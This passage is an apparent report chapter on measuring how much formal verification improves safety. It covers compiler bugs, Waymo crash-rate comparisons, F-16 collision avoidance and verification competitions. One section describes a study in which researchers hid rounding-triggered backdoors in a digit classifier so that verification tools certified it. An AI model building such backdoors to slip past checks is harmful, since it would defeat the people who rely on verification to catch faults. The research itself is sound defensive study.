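Tests of verified software show which faults proofs have missed. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Its developers proved that the translation preserves what the code does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

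Over three years of testing compilers, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning, including CompCert, but CompCert's bugs were in parts that its proof did not cover. According to the researchers' paper, as quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), all the other compilers had bugs in the "middle end", the stage between reading the source code and producing instructions, but CompCert had none there. About six years of processor time spent testing the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 revealed no wrong code.

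This is good evidence that the proof kept out a whole class of bugs, because the other compilers were given the same kind of test. The comparison was not controlled, though, since different teams wrote the compilers for different purposes. Csmith also did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. Testing also helped the unverified compilers catch up, as developers fixed most of the bugs reported in two of them, GCC and LLVM. In two later runs of a million random programs each, CompCert again produced no wrong code, and GCC produced wrong code only once.

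Yang and colleagues conclude that verified compilers still need testing, because the specification may be wrong and the proof usually leaves out parts such as the parser, which reads the source code. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software and tools, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

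Neither study measures how many failures the proofs prevented in use. A bug triggered by a random program may never affect a real program, and researchers can't directly count failures that a proof prevented. To estimate that number, they would need comparable software developed without proofs.

### Proofs that ignore rounding

Most tools for verifying neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but real networks use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both.

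Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs for which two verification tools had given false proofs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the problem also affects tools that allow for rounding in their own calculations. Those tools correctly bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's output can fall outside those bounds.

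To demonstrate this, the researchers hid backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Part of the network computes a sum like the ones above, and the result shows which precision or order of addition was used. Under the conditions the researchers chose, the network then gives wrong answers. Its accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. One version worked on a graphics processor when it received ten images at a time, but failed when it received them one by one.

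The researchers then ran eight verification tools, in ten configurations, on 100 images. A configuration detected a backdoor if it refused to certify any of the images.

| Trigger | Configurations that missed the backdoor | Where the backdoor became active |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 | At the chosen precision |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 computing environments |
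| Order of addition, harder to detect | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes with the harder backdoor to luck, since the tools' methods don't guarantee that they cover every order of addition. The hardest backdoor never became active in their tests, so that result shows a gap in the proofs but not a failure in use. They offer no solution, but expect that a tool would need the exact precision and order of operations in the deployed system.

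An attacker in effect designed these networks, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Murray tested this on three image classifiers with an earlier certification tool, which was itself formally verified and used exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for all three networks, but those from the first search involved image changes of about two millionths or less. Murray found none for ordinary test images with changes of the usual size.

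Murray then altered the networks by adding a large number, such as a million, to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling its effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but greatly increases rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The tool still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two networks, at least 204 certificates (2.5%) and 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

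Murray's own tool allows for rounding and rejected all the false certificates. With 32-bit arithmetic, the share of digit images with both a correct answer and a certificate fell only slightly, from 95.40% to 95.17%. For colour photographs it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measurements made before deployment could raise it to 27.52%. With 64-bit arithmetic there was no drop. On this evidence, rounding is a serious concern when a network comes from an untrusted source, but appears to be a small one for ordinary networks like these three. Larger networks or lower precision could change that.

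Another solution is to verify the code that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verification tools on 912 programs with known correct answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. About one verdict in five was therefore wrong, which is too many for a safety argument. Most of the tools had improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark was released.

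### What a benchmark should log

To calculate how much a proof could help, organisers need to record whether each of its assumptions held before every accident. They should do this for the unverified system too, because its accidents determine the limit. The table gives an invented log of the unverified car's 100 accidents.

| Assumption | How to check it | Share of driving time it held | Accidents when only this assumption was broken |
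|---|---|---|---|
| The radar measures the gap to within a metre | Compare with an independent sensor | 99.5% | 18 |
| The brakes reach the assumed strength | Measure deceleration in hard braking | 97% | 12 |
| The car ahead brakes no harder than assumed | Track its speed | 99.9% | 6 |
| The controller decides every 0.1 seconds | Record the time of each decision | 99.99% | 1 |
| The network runs with the assumed arithmetic | Record the hardware, software and precision | 100% | 0 |

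Another three accidents happened when more than one assumption was broken, and 60 happened when all of them held. Developers can also use the log to choose which assumption to work on next. A proof that covered weaker brakes could prevent up to 12 more accidents, but covering late decisions could prevent only one more.

Fulton and colleagues recommend that autonomous systems keep checking their modelling assumptions while they operate. In a benchmark, these checks must use measurements from outside the system, such as the true positions in a simulation.

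Organisers also need to record when each assumption first failed. If the controller brakes too late and the car then skids, the brakes fall short of their assumed strength only after the controller's mistake, so that accident belongs with the 60 that a proof could have prevented.

The share of accidents that happened while the proof's assumptions held is an estimate. If the assumptions held in 60 of 100 accidents, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%. If the log contains only ten accidents and the assumptions held in six, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

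Finally, organisers should investigate any accident that the verified car has while every recorded assumption holds. A correct proof of the right property would have ruled it out, so either the proof or the specification is wrong, or the list of assumptions is incomplete. Until they find the cause, they shouldn't credit the proof with preventing similar accidents.

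## Checking benchmark results against real operation

A benchmark result is useful only if it predicts what happens in use. Systems that do better in the benchmark should have fewer accidents, by about as much as the benchmark predicts. Suppose a verified controller has a risk ratio of 0.4 in the benchmark compared with an unverified one, apparently preventing 60% of accidents. If the ratio on the road is 0.8, the benchmark ranked the two correctly but overstated the benefit threefold. If the ratio on the road is 1.2, the verified controller has more accidents than the unverified one, and the benchmark ranked them in the wrong order.

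Ranking one pair of systems correctly is weak evidence that a benchmark predicts real operation, because a random guess would be right half the time. Organisers would need field results for several pairs of systems, and they should publish their predictions before those results come in. The question of whether test results match real operation also arises with crash-test ratings for cars and standards for judging simulations.

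### Errors of simulation, scenario choice and metric

A wrong prediction can come from the simulator, the choice of scenarios or the metric. The table gives an example of each for the car that follows another.

| Source of error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones | Run the same case in the simulator and on a track |
| Scenario choice | Hard braking ahead is twice as common in the benchmark as in traffic | Compare the benchmark with recorded traffic |
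| Metric | Near misses fall but collisions don't | Compare near misses with accident records |

These errors can cancel out. If the strong brakes halve the number of crashes and the extra hard braking doubles it, the crash rate is correct, but it would still be wrong for a car that crashes mainly when others cut in.

A simulated crash rate is also hard to interpret on its own. *TeraSim* (2025) introduces a simulator of everyday traffic and uses it to test the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the planner crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, which the paper compares with 1.86 times per million miles for an average human driver. The researchers gave the planner the true positions of everything around it, so the rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors and should, if anything, be too low. Either the planner is very poor in ordinary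 traffic, or the simulated traffic is more dangerous than real traffic. Crash records from real cars using the same planner would help show which explanation is right.

### From a simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) looked for simulation errors by running the same cases in a simulator and on a track. In their scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. They varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. "Formal" in the title refers to the precise descriptions of the scenario and the requirement, as the researchers did not prove anything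 about the car.

The simulator contained a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. The car used Apollo 3.5, another open-source driving system, both in the simulator and on the track. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases broke the requirement. The researchers chose seven of these cases for the track: two that were unsafe, three that were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases, and two that were safe and had safe neighbours. They left out a group of failures with long waits because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

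On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe neighbours | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, and in one of the five the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation (93.3%) stayed safe. If the simulation had no predictive value, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs coming from the eight runs of unsafe cases would be less than 1%. That calculation treats all 23 runs as independent, although most repeated a case. The simulator was helpful for choosing track tests, which matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day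 for about 25 runs.

The study provides weaker evidence about how often the car would fail. Suppose that 62.5% of all the unsafe simulated cases, and 1 in 15 of the safe ones, would be unsafe in reality. The real failure rate would then be

0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067 ≈ 7.8%

or about four times the simulated rate. Most of these failures would come from cases that were safe in simulation. The figure is probably too high, because ten of the 15 safe runs used cases that the researchers had picked for being close to failure. Even so, organisers who want to estimate a rate need to check the safe cases as carefully as the failures.

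Results also varied widely between runs of the same case. In one safe case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In another, it was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one track run. Part of the variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Errors in the car's GPS position, less detailed simulated LiDAR data and the use of different computers may also have contributed.

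To reduce the effect of the timing, the researchers took the dummy's actual movements from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest difference between two paths in space or time, with one metre or one second counting as 1. The average distance was 5 to 11 between the track and the simulations, and 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

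If this distance were small, developers could apply a safety result from the simulator to the real car. For example, if the simulated car always stays at least 5 metres from the pedestrian and the real car is never more than 1 metre from the simulated one, the real car stays at least 4 metres away. These differences are too large for this argument, and Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator could not yet support guarantees about the real car.

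The researchers also looked for the cause of each unsafe run. In four, which they attributed to planning, the car kept switching between yielding and going first. In another, the car wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. The only collision happened after the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A proof about the planner that assumed correct perception would not have covered that run.

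### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

A track cannot show how often dangerous situations occur in traffic. The best-developed method for measuring safety in operation comes from studies of Waymo's driverless taxis, which compare their crash rate with that of human drivers:

rate ratio = (driverless crashes ÷ driverless miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. The researchers did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Driverless Waymo cars did not use freeways in those years, so the researchers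 excluded freeways from the human figures.

Matching the crashes was harder because companies had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about almost any contact, whereas people in the United States leave more than half of all crashes unreported to the police, including about a third of those with injuries. The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, and two with incomplete descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the description whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

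Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate ratio is 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes per mile. The next table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how much this ratio depends on which crashes are included.

| Waymo crashes included | Crashes | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Only those judged "yes" | 25 | 0.12 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 0.32 |
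| All, however minor | 372 | 1.8 |

The comparison in the last row is unfair to Waymo because the human figure leaves out most minor contacts. Someone who divided the federal crash count by Waymo's mileage and compared the result with that figure would conclude that the cars crash almost twice as often as people.

As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the incidents judged "yes", 42% of those judged "maybe" and 16% of those judged "no". They think this suggests their count of reportable crashes is, if anything, too high. However, the percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. This probably makes little difference to the ratio, because police involvement does not always lead to a crash report.

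### Confidence intervals and crash types

Human drivers had about 900,000 crashes in the comparison, so nearly all of the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

0.32 × e^(±1.96 ÷ √64), or 0.25 to 0.40

The interval does not include mistakes in judging which crashes people would report. It also becomes much wider for single types of crash.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
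|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, the kind of crash a proof about cruise control concerns. The result for cyclists is consistent with anything from far fewer crashes than human drivers have to more than three times as many.

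### Two ways to match human and driverless crashes

In its own published comparison, Waymo takes the opposite approach to unreported crashes. It keeps its minor injury crashes in the count and raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

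| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | 0.28 and 1.49 (81% fewer) | 0.67 and 3.77 (82% fewer) |
| The same for San Francisco | 0.31 and 1.27 (76% fewer) | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% fewer) |

The two studies' overall results agree closely, but partly because both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times those of Teoh and colleagues. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for human drivers is more than five times theirs. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to location, because Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself. Without the allowance, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

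With more miles, the figures for cyclists are also clearer. Waymo's cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, while the company estimates that human drivers would have had 65. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, because human drivers would cause only about 3 over 271 million miles at the national rate.

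These latest figures have not been peer reviewed, although Waymo uses methods from papers that have. The most recent of those papers, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier peer-reviewed paper by the same group covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

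A less obvious mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the vehicle rate is the right comparison. The human rate in *TeraSim* is close to the crash rate. If it counts crashes, using the vehicle rate instead would make the planner's rate about 1,300 times the human rate, down from about 2,200 times.

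### Gaps in the federal data

NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their driverless cars travel. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether its cars were safer than Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require mileage. The mix can reveal a weakness, such as a high share of crashes during turns, but not a crash rate.

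Teoh and colleagues also criticise the reports. Companies often submit several for one crash, remove parts of the description and use vague terms such as "minor damage". Readers cannot clearly tell who or what was driving just before the impact, or whether a remote operator was steering the car or only advising it. A change in June 2025 raised the threshold for reporting damage, which should reduce the number of trivial incidents reported. The researchers want NHTSA to mark one main record per crash, adopt the injury scale that police use, and collect mileage by month, place and mode of operation. They think reading every description will become unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warns that the present system could not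 support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

Measuring the effect of verification would require still more data, including which software version each car ran, which components developers had verified, and whether each proof's assumptions held.

### Why these figures cannot isolate verification

The Waymo studies compare a whole system with human drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or distracted. The system includes the sensors, maps, software, remote staff and the company's choice of where to drive. The studies can't show whether formal verification contributed a lot to the 68% reduction or nothing, because there is no comparable fleet without it.

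Some of the difference in injuries also comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 had no one inside. Crashes with empty cars damaged only property 81% of the time, compared with 55% for cars with people inside.

The same data can be used to estimate how hard it would be to detect verification's effect. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. If a proof of legal safety (that the car never causes an accident) had prevented all ten and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen by 16%, from 1.28 to 1.08 crashes per million miles. By the formula for comparing two systems, a study would need about 460 million miles each from a verified and an unverified fleet to detect that reduction. Waymo's entire driverless fleet had driven 271 million miles by June 2026.

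If the study counted only crashes in which the car was the main contributor, about 40 million miles per fleet would be enough. The people who classify the crashes should not know which cars had the verified software. The study would also have to report the total number of crashes, in case other drivers hit the verified cars more often.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

Investigators can sometimes identify a particular crash that the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevented, which nobody can do in the Waymo studies. The US Air Force began installing the system in F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover and the pilot hasn't acted, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during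 a hard turn, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the resulting dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

An unconscious pilot cannot pull up, so a crash was almost certain without the system. The evidence that the system prevented a crash is weaker when the pilot was only distracted and might have noticed the ground in time. A list of prevented crashes also isn't enough to calculate a risk ratio, which requires the failures too. For example, if the system had prevented 12 crashes, failed to prevent 4 and caused none, there would have been 4 crashes with the system and 16 without it, a ratio of 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25.

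Auto GCAS is conventional software, not a trained network, and its developers tested it extensively in flight. The research website CPS-VO lists a 2018 formal verification benchmark on the same problem, *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, by Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues. The Air Force had already been using the system for four years, so the benchmark could not have contributed to its original release. The saves are strong evidence that the whole system works. To credit formal verification with any of them, investigators would have to show that a version developed by testing alone would have failed in the same dive.

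### Field studies that could isolate verification

Three field study designs could isolate the effect of verification, as long as the verified and tested versions are as comparable as the arms of a benchmark.

In a staged release, a company gives the verified version to a random half of its cars and the tested version to the other half, and runs both halves in the same areas at the same times. Random assignment matters because crash rates also change for other reasons. Waymo's rate in the IIHS study fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. If the company had released a verified component at the end of 2023, researchers comparing the rates before and after could have credited the component with the whole reduction. The drawback of a staged release is that the cars must drive many miles.

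A company can also run a monitor silently, so that it records when it would have intervened but does not act. Suppose the monitor is silent in half the fleet and active in the other half, and both halves drive the same distance. The silent half has 40 crashes, and the monitor would have intervened before 25 of them, so it could have prevented up to 63%. The active half has 22 crashes, so the monitor reduced crashes by about 45%. Some interventions may have come too late, and some may have caused new crashes. With so few crashes, chance could also explain part of the difference between the two percentages.

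This measures only the benefit of having the monitor. To measure the benefit of its proof, the company could run a verified and an unverified monitor silently in the same cars and examine every situation in which only one of them would have acted. Because both monitors see the same traffic, this needs far fewer miles than comparing two separate fleets. Pek's study of a recorded commuter drive used a similar method with one safety layer. Silent records are limited, however, because if a monitor had actually braked, everything after that point in the recording might have happened differently.

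The third design is to replay recorded incidents in a simulator. Investigators first reproduce the incident with the software that was in the car. If the simulated car doesn't crash as the real one did, they can't rely on that case. Otherwise, they substitute the tested version and the verified version in turn, with simulated road users who react to the car. The method is inexpensive, and it can show why one version avoids a crash that the other doesn't.

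Replaying only past crashes favours any new version. Suppose investigators replay 50 crashes by tested cars and the verified version avoids 30. This looks like a 60% reduction, but the sample excludes trips that the tested version completed safely and the verified version would have crashed on. Investigators therefore also need to replay ordinary trips and near misses, weighted by how often they occur. Once verified cars are on the road, investigators can also replay those cars' crashes with the tested version.

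## How benchmarks came into use in software verification and computing

A safety benchmark would achieve little if nobody used it. Developers of verification software have competed on shared problems since the 1990s, and buyers of computer hardware use benchmark scores to compare products. These examples show what attracts users to a benchmark, but they rely on results that, unlike accident rates, a computer can check exactly or measure within a day.

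### SAT solvers and checkable answers

The oldest of these competitions is for programs that solve the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a set of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and a solver has to find values that meet every condition or show that none exist. Engineers can turn many practical questions into this form, such as whether a circuit can ever give a wrong output. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists three early competitions, the first in 1992, and a regular series since 2002.

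Solvers all read text files in the same format, which Johnson and Trick proposed in 1993. Each condition is a list of numbers ending in 0, and at least one item in the list must be true. For example, the line "1 -2 0" means that variable 1 is true or variable 2 is false.

The competitors supply most of the problems. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each team in the main track contributes 20 new ones. At least ten must take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute to solve, but the team's own solver must be able to solve them within an hour. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers chose from 1,260 new problems on subjects from cryptography to timetables. The organisers removed those that MiniSat solved within ten minutes and took at most 14 from any contributor. The final set had 300 new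 problems and 100 old ones.

If a solver finds values that meet the conditions, it prints them, and a simple program can check them. If it reports that no such values exist, it has to supply a proof. In 2020, one program checked each proof and rewrote it in a simpler form, and a second, formally verified program checked the rewritten proof. The second program sometimes ran out of time or memory, but it never rejected a proof that the first had accepted.

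A single wrong answer disqualifies a solver. Of the 64 solver versions entered in 2020, the organisers disqualified six for printing wrong values and moved four to another track for invalid proofs. Because solvers have to justify their answers, the organisers can use problems that nobody has solved. In 2020, 130 of the 400 problems had no known answer.

Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. The organisers allowed up to 45,000 seconds to check each proof, nine times as long as a solver had to produce it. KIT (2026), the German university where researchers develop the solver Mallob, reports that a version of Mallob with real-time proof checking did much worse than the standard version in 2026. The version with checking also used a different underlying solver, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

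### How much SAT solvers have improved

Because the file format has lasted, researchers can run old solvers on newer problems. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this to compare the effect of better solvers with that of faster computers. They tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, each on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. The table shows how many of 200 problems each group solved, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem.

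| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| New solvers | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better solvers contributed at least as much as better hardware. But the comparison may favour the new solvers, because developers had often tuned their solvers on this set of problems, which came from contests in 2009 and 2012.

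In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) reran winning SAT solvers from 1992 to 2022 on identical computers, using problems from six competitions held between 2002 and 2022. Newer solvers generally did better on every set of problems. Progress was slow in most years, with a large jump every three to five years. The researchers acknowledge that they all organise or enter the competition, so they have an interest in showing progress. But the result is hard to explain by tuning alone, since a solver from 2022 is unlikely to have been tuned to problems from 2002.

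### SMT-COMP

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT to conditions on numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. If x is a whole number, the conditions x > 3 and x < 5 have one solution, x = 4. Adding the condition x ≠ 4 leaves no solution. Reluplex, the early tool for verifying collision-avoidance networks, is an SMT solver adapted to neural networks.

The competition for these solvers, SMT-COMP, takes its problems from SMT-LIB, a public library to which researchers and tool users contribute. The library's file format is also called SMT-LIB. The rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) give preference to problems with an application outside SMT research.

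SMT-COMP checks answers less strictly than the SAT Competition. In its main track, a solver only has to report whether a solution exists. When the right answer is unknown, the organisers drop the problem if two solvers with no known errors disagree. Otherwise, they accept whatever each solver reports, so nobody would notice if every solver made the same mistake.

In another track, the solver must also give a solution, which a separate program checks. In yet another, it must pick out a set of conditions that contradict each other. For example, given x > 3, x < 5, x ≠ 4 and y > 0, where x is a whole number, it could pick the first three. Other solvers then vote on whether the chosen conditions conflict.

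The organisers remove problems that every solver in recent years has solved in less than a second. They also limit the number of problems, because the 2025 competition needed almost ten years of processor time. Since the problems change, comparing scores from different years doesn't measure progress. To measure it, researchers would have to rerun old and new solvers on the same problems, as Biere and colleagues did for SAT.

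### SV-COMP

SV-COMP, which began in 2012, tests tools that verify whole programs. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. One property is that the program never uses memory it has not reserved. Anyone can add tasks to the public collection. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition evaluated 74 verification tools and had 36,402 C tasks, up from 33,353 the year before.

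Some of the programs come from widely used software, such as Linux device drivers and a code library from Amazon Web Services. Others come from Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from other software on a server. The module accounted for 836 tasks in 2026, up from 146 in 2025.

A tool usually has to support its answer with a witness, a file that helps another tool check the result. For a violation, the witness describes how the program being verified reaches the error. For a proof, it lists facts that hold while that program runs. A verification tool has 15 minutes of processor time for each task, and the checker has 90 seconds for a violation or five minutes for a proof. The limit for checking proofs was 15 minutes until 2026, when the organisers cut it to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to verify.

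SV-COMP has no usable witness format for proofs about some programs, including those in the categories for arrays and floating-point numbers. For these programs, it relies on the expected answer alone. Programs that run neural networks use both arrays and floating-point numbers, so their proofs are among the hardest to check with witnesses.

SV-COMP awards two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, whereas VNN-COMP rewards the two equally. SV-COMP also deducts 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a false proof. But the score still depends on how many tasks a tool solves, and the growth in tasks and tools since 2012 measures participation rather than performance.

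### Use of the tools and use of the benchmarks

Companies have used all three kinds of tool. Froleyks and colleagues name hardware verification, automated planning and test generation for circuits as the first major applications of SAT solvers. AWS's Zelkova tool turns customers' access policies into SMT problems to check, for instance, whether a policy lets anyone on the internet read stored files. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks Windows device drivers for mistakes in how they use the operating system.

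This doesn't show that the competitions led companies to adopt the tools. Microsoft offered its driver checker before SV-COMP existed. AWS may have benefited indirectly, if competition made the solvers inside Zelkova faster. Biere and colleagues note that the SAT competitions have been credited as a main reason solvers improved, but there is no comparable field that developed without a competition to test this against.

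The benchmarks are used mainly by researchers and tool developers, who test new ideas on past competition problems and report the results in papers. A few companies also take part. In 2026, Huawei offered prizes totalling 5,000 euros for the best tools on a selection of programs that do several things at once. Teams that included a Huawei employee could not win these prizes.

### MLPerf and the buyers of AI hardware

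MLPerf, managed by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run machine-learning models. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) introduced the tests for running trained models. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks lacked industry-wide input from the designers of machine-learning systems, so experts in hardware, software and machine learning agreed on the MLPerf tests.

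A buyer can't easily compare two computers if each manufacturer tests with its own model, data and definition of speed. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the scores as technical information for customers buying and tuning AI systems, and reports 27 participants in that round. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to take part, which most developers of academic verification tools lack.

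In MLPerf's closed division, everyone runs the same model, so differences in speed come from the hardware and the software that runs the model. The open division allows other models and retraining.

### MLPerf Automotive

MLCommons and the Autonomous Vehicle Compute Consortium (AVCC) started the automotive version together. When they released a trial version in June 2024, they said they wanted to help carmakers and their suppliers choose hardware and software. They planned to release version 1.0 by the end of that year, but a smaller version, 0.5, came first.

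*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the benchmark. Version 0.5 has three perception tasks: finding objects in a flat image, labelling every part of an image, and locating objects in three dimensions. Version 1.0 adds a model that covers the whole process from camera images to a driving plan, and a language model for the car's information and entertainment system. MLCommons' results page, also titled *MLPerf Automotive*, lists only the version 0.5 tasks.

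MLCommons supplies the data, a program that sends queries to the computer, and software that measures accuracy. Each participant submits one run for speed, another for accuracy, and tests that check compliance with the rules. In the closed division, participants may not retrain the model, store answers for reuse, or prepare the data in ways that exploit knowledge of the benchmark. Production and development systems are open to audit, but early engineering samples are not. MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates results after publication and keeps a public log of the changes.

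For the driving tasks, the score is the time within which the computer completes 99.9% of queries. On the graphics processor that Shojaei and colleagues used as a reference, this was 592 milliseconds for finding objects in a high-resolution image. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers almost 18 metres in that time, which gives a carmaker reason to want a faster computer. The other 0.1% of queries can take longer, which means about one slow result every 67 seconds if a camera sends 15 images a second.

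A good score does not mean that a car drives safely. The benchmark does not include braking, roads or other traffic, and it measures accuracy only relative to a reference model. If that model scores 60 out of 100 for finding objects, a computer that has to reach 99.9% of its accuracy needs only 59.94, and could miss the same pedestrians as the reference model.

Shojaei and colleagues helped build the benchmark, and several of them work for chip companies. They see "strong indications" that carmakers and suppliers are starting to include the benchmark in requests for information and price quotations. Carmakers, suppliers and chip designers all attend the working group's meetings, so buyers can ask for tests that matter to them. Using the results in sales creates a legal problem because many public driving datasets forbid commercial use, so the organisers seek explicit permission for the data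 they use.

### Tuning to the test, stale problems and favourable categories

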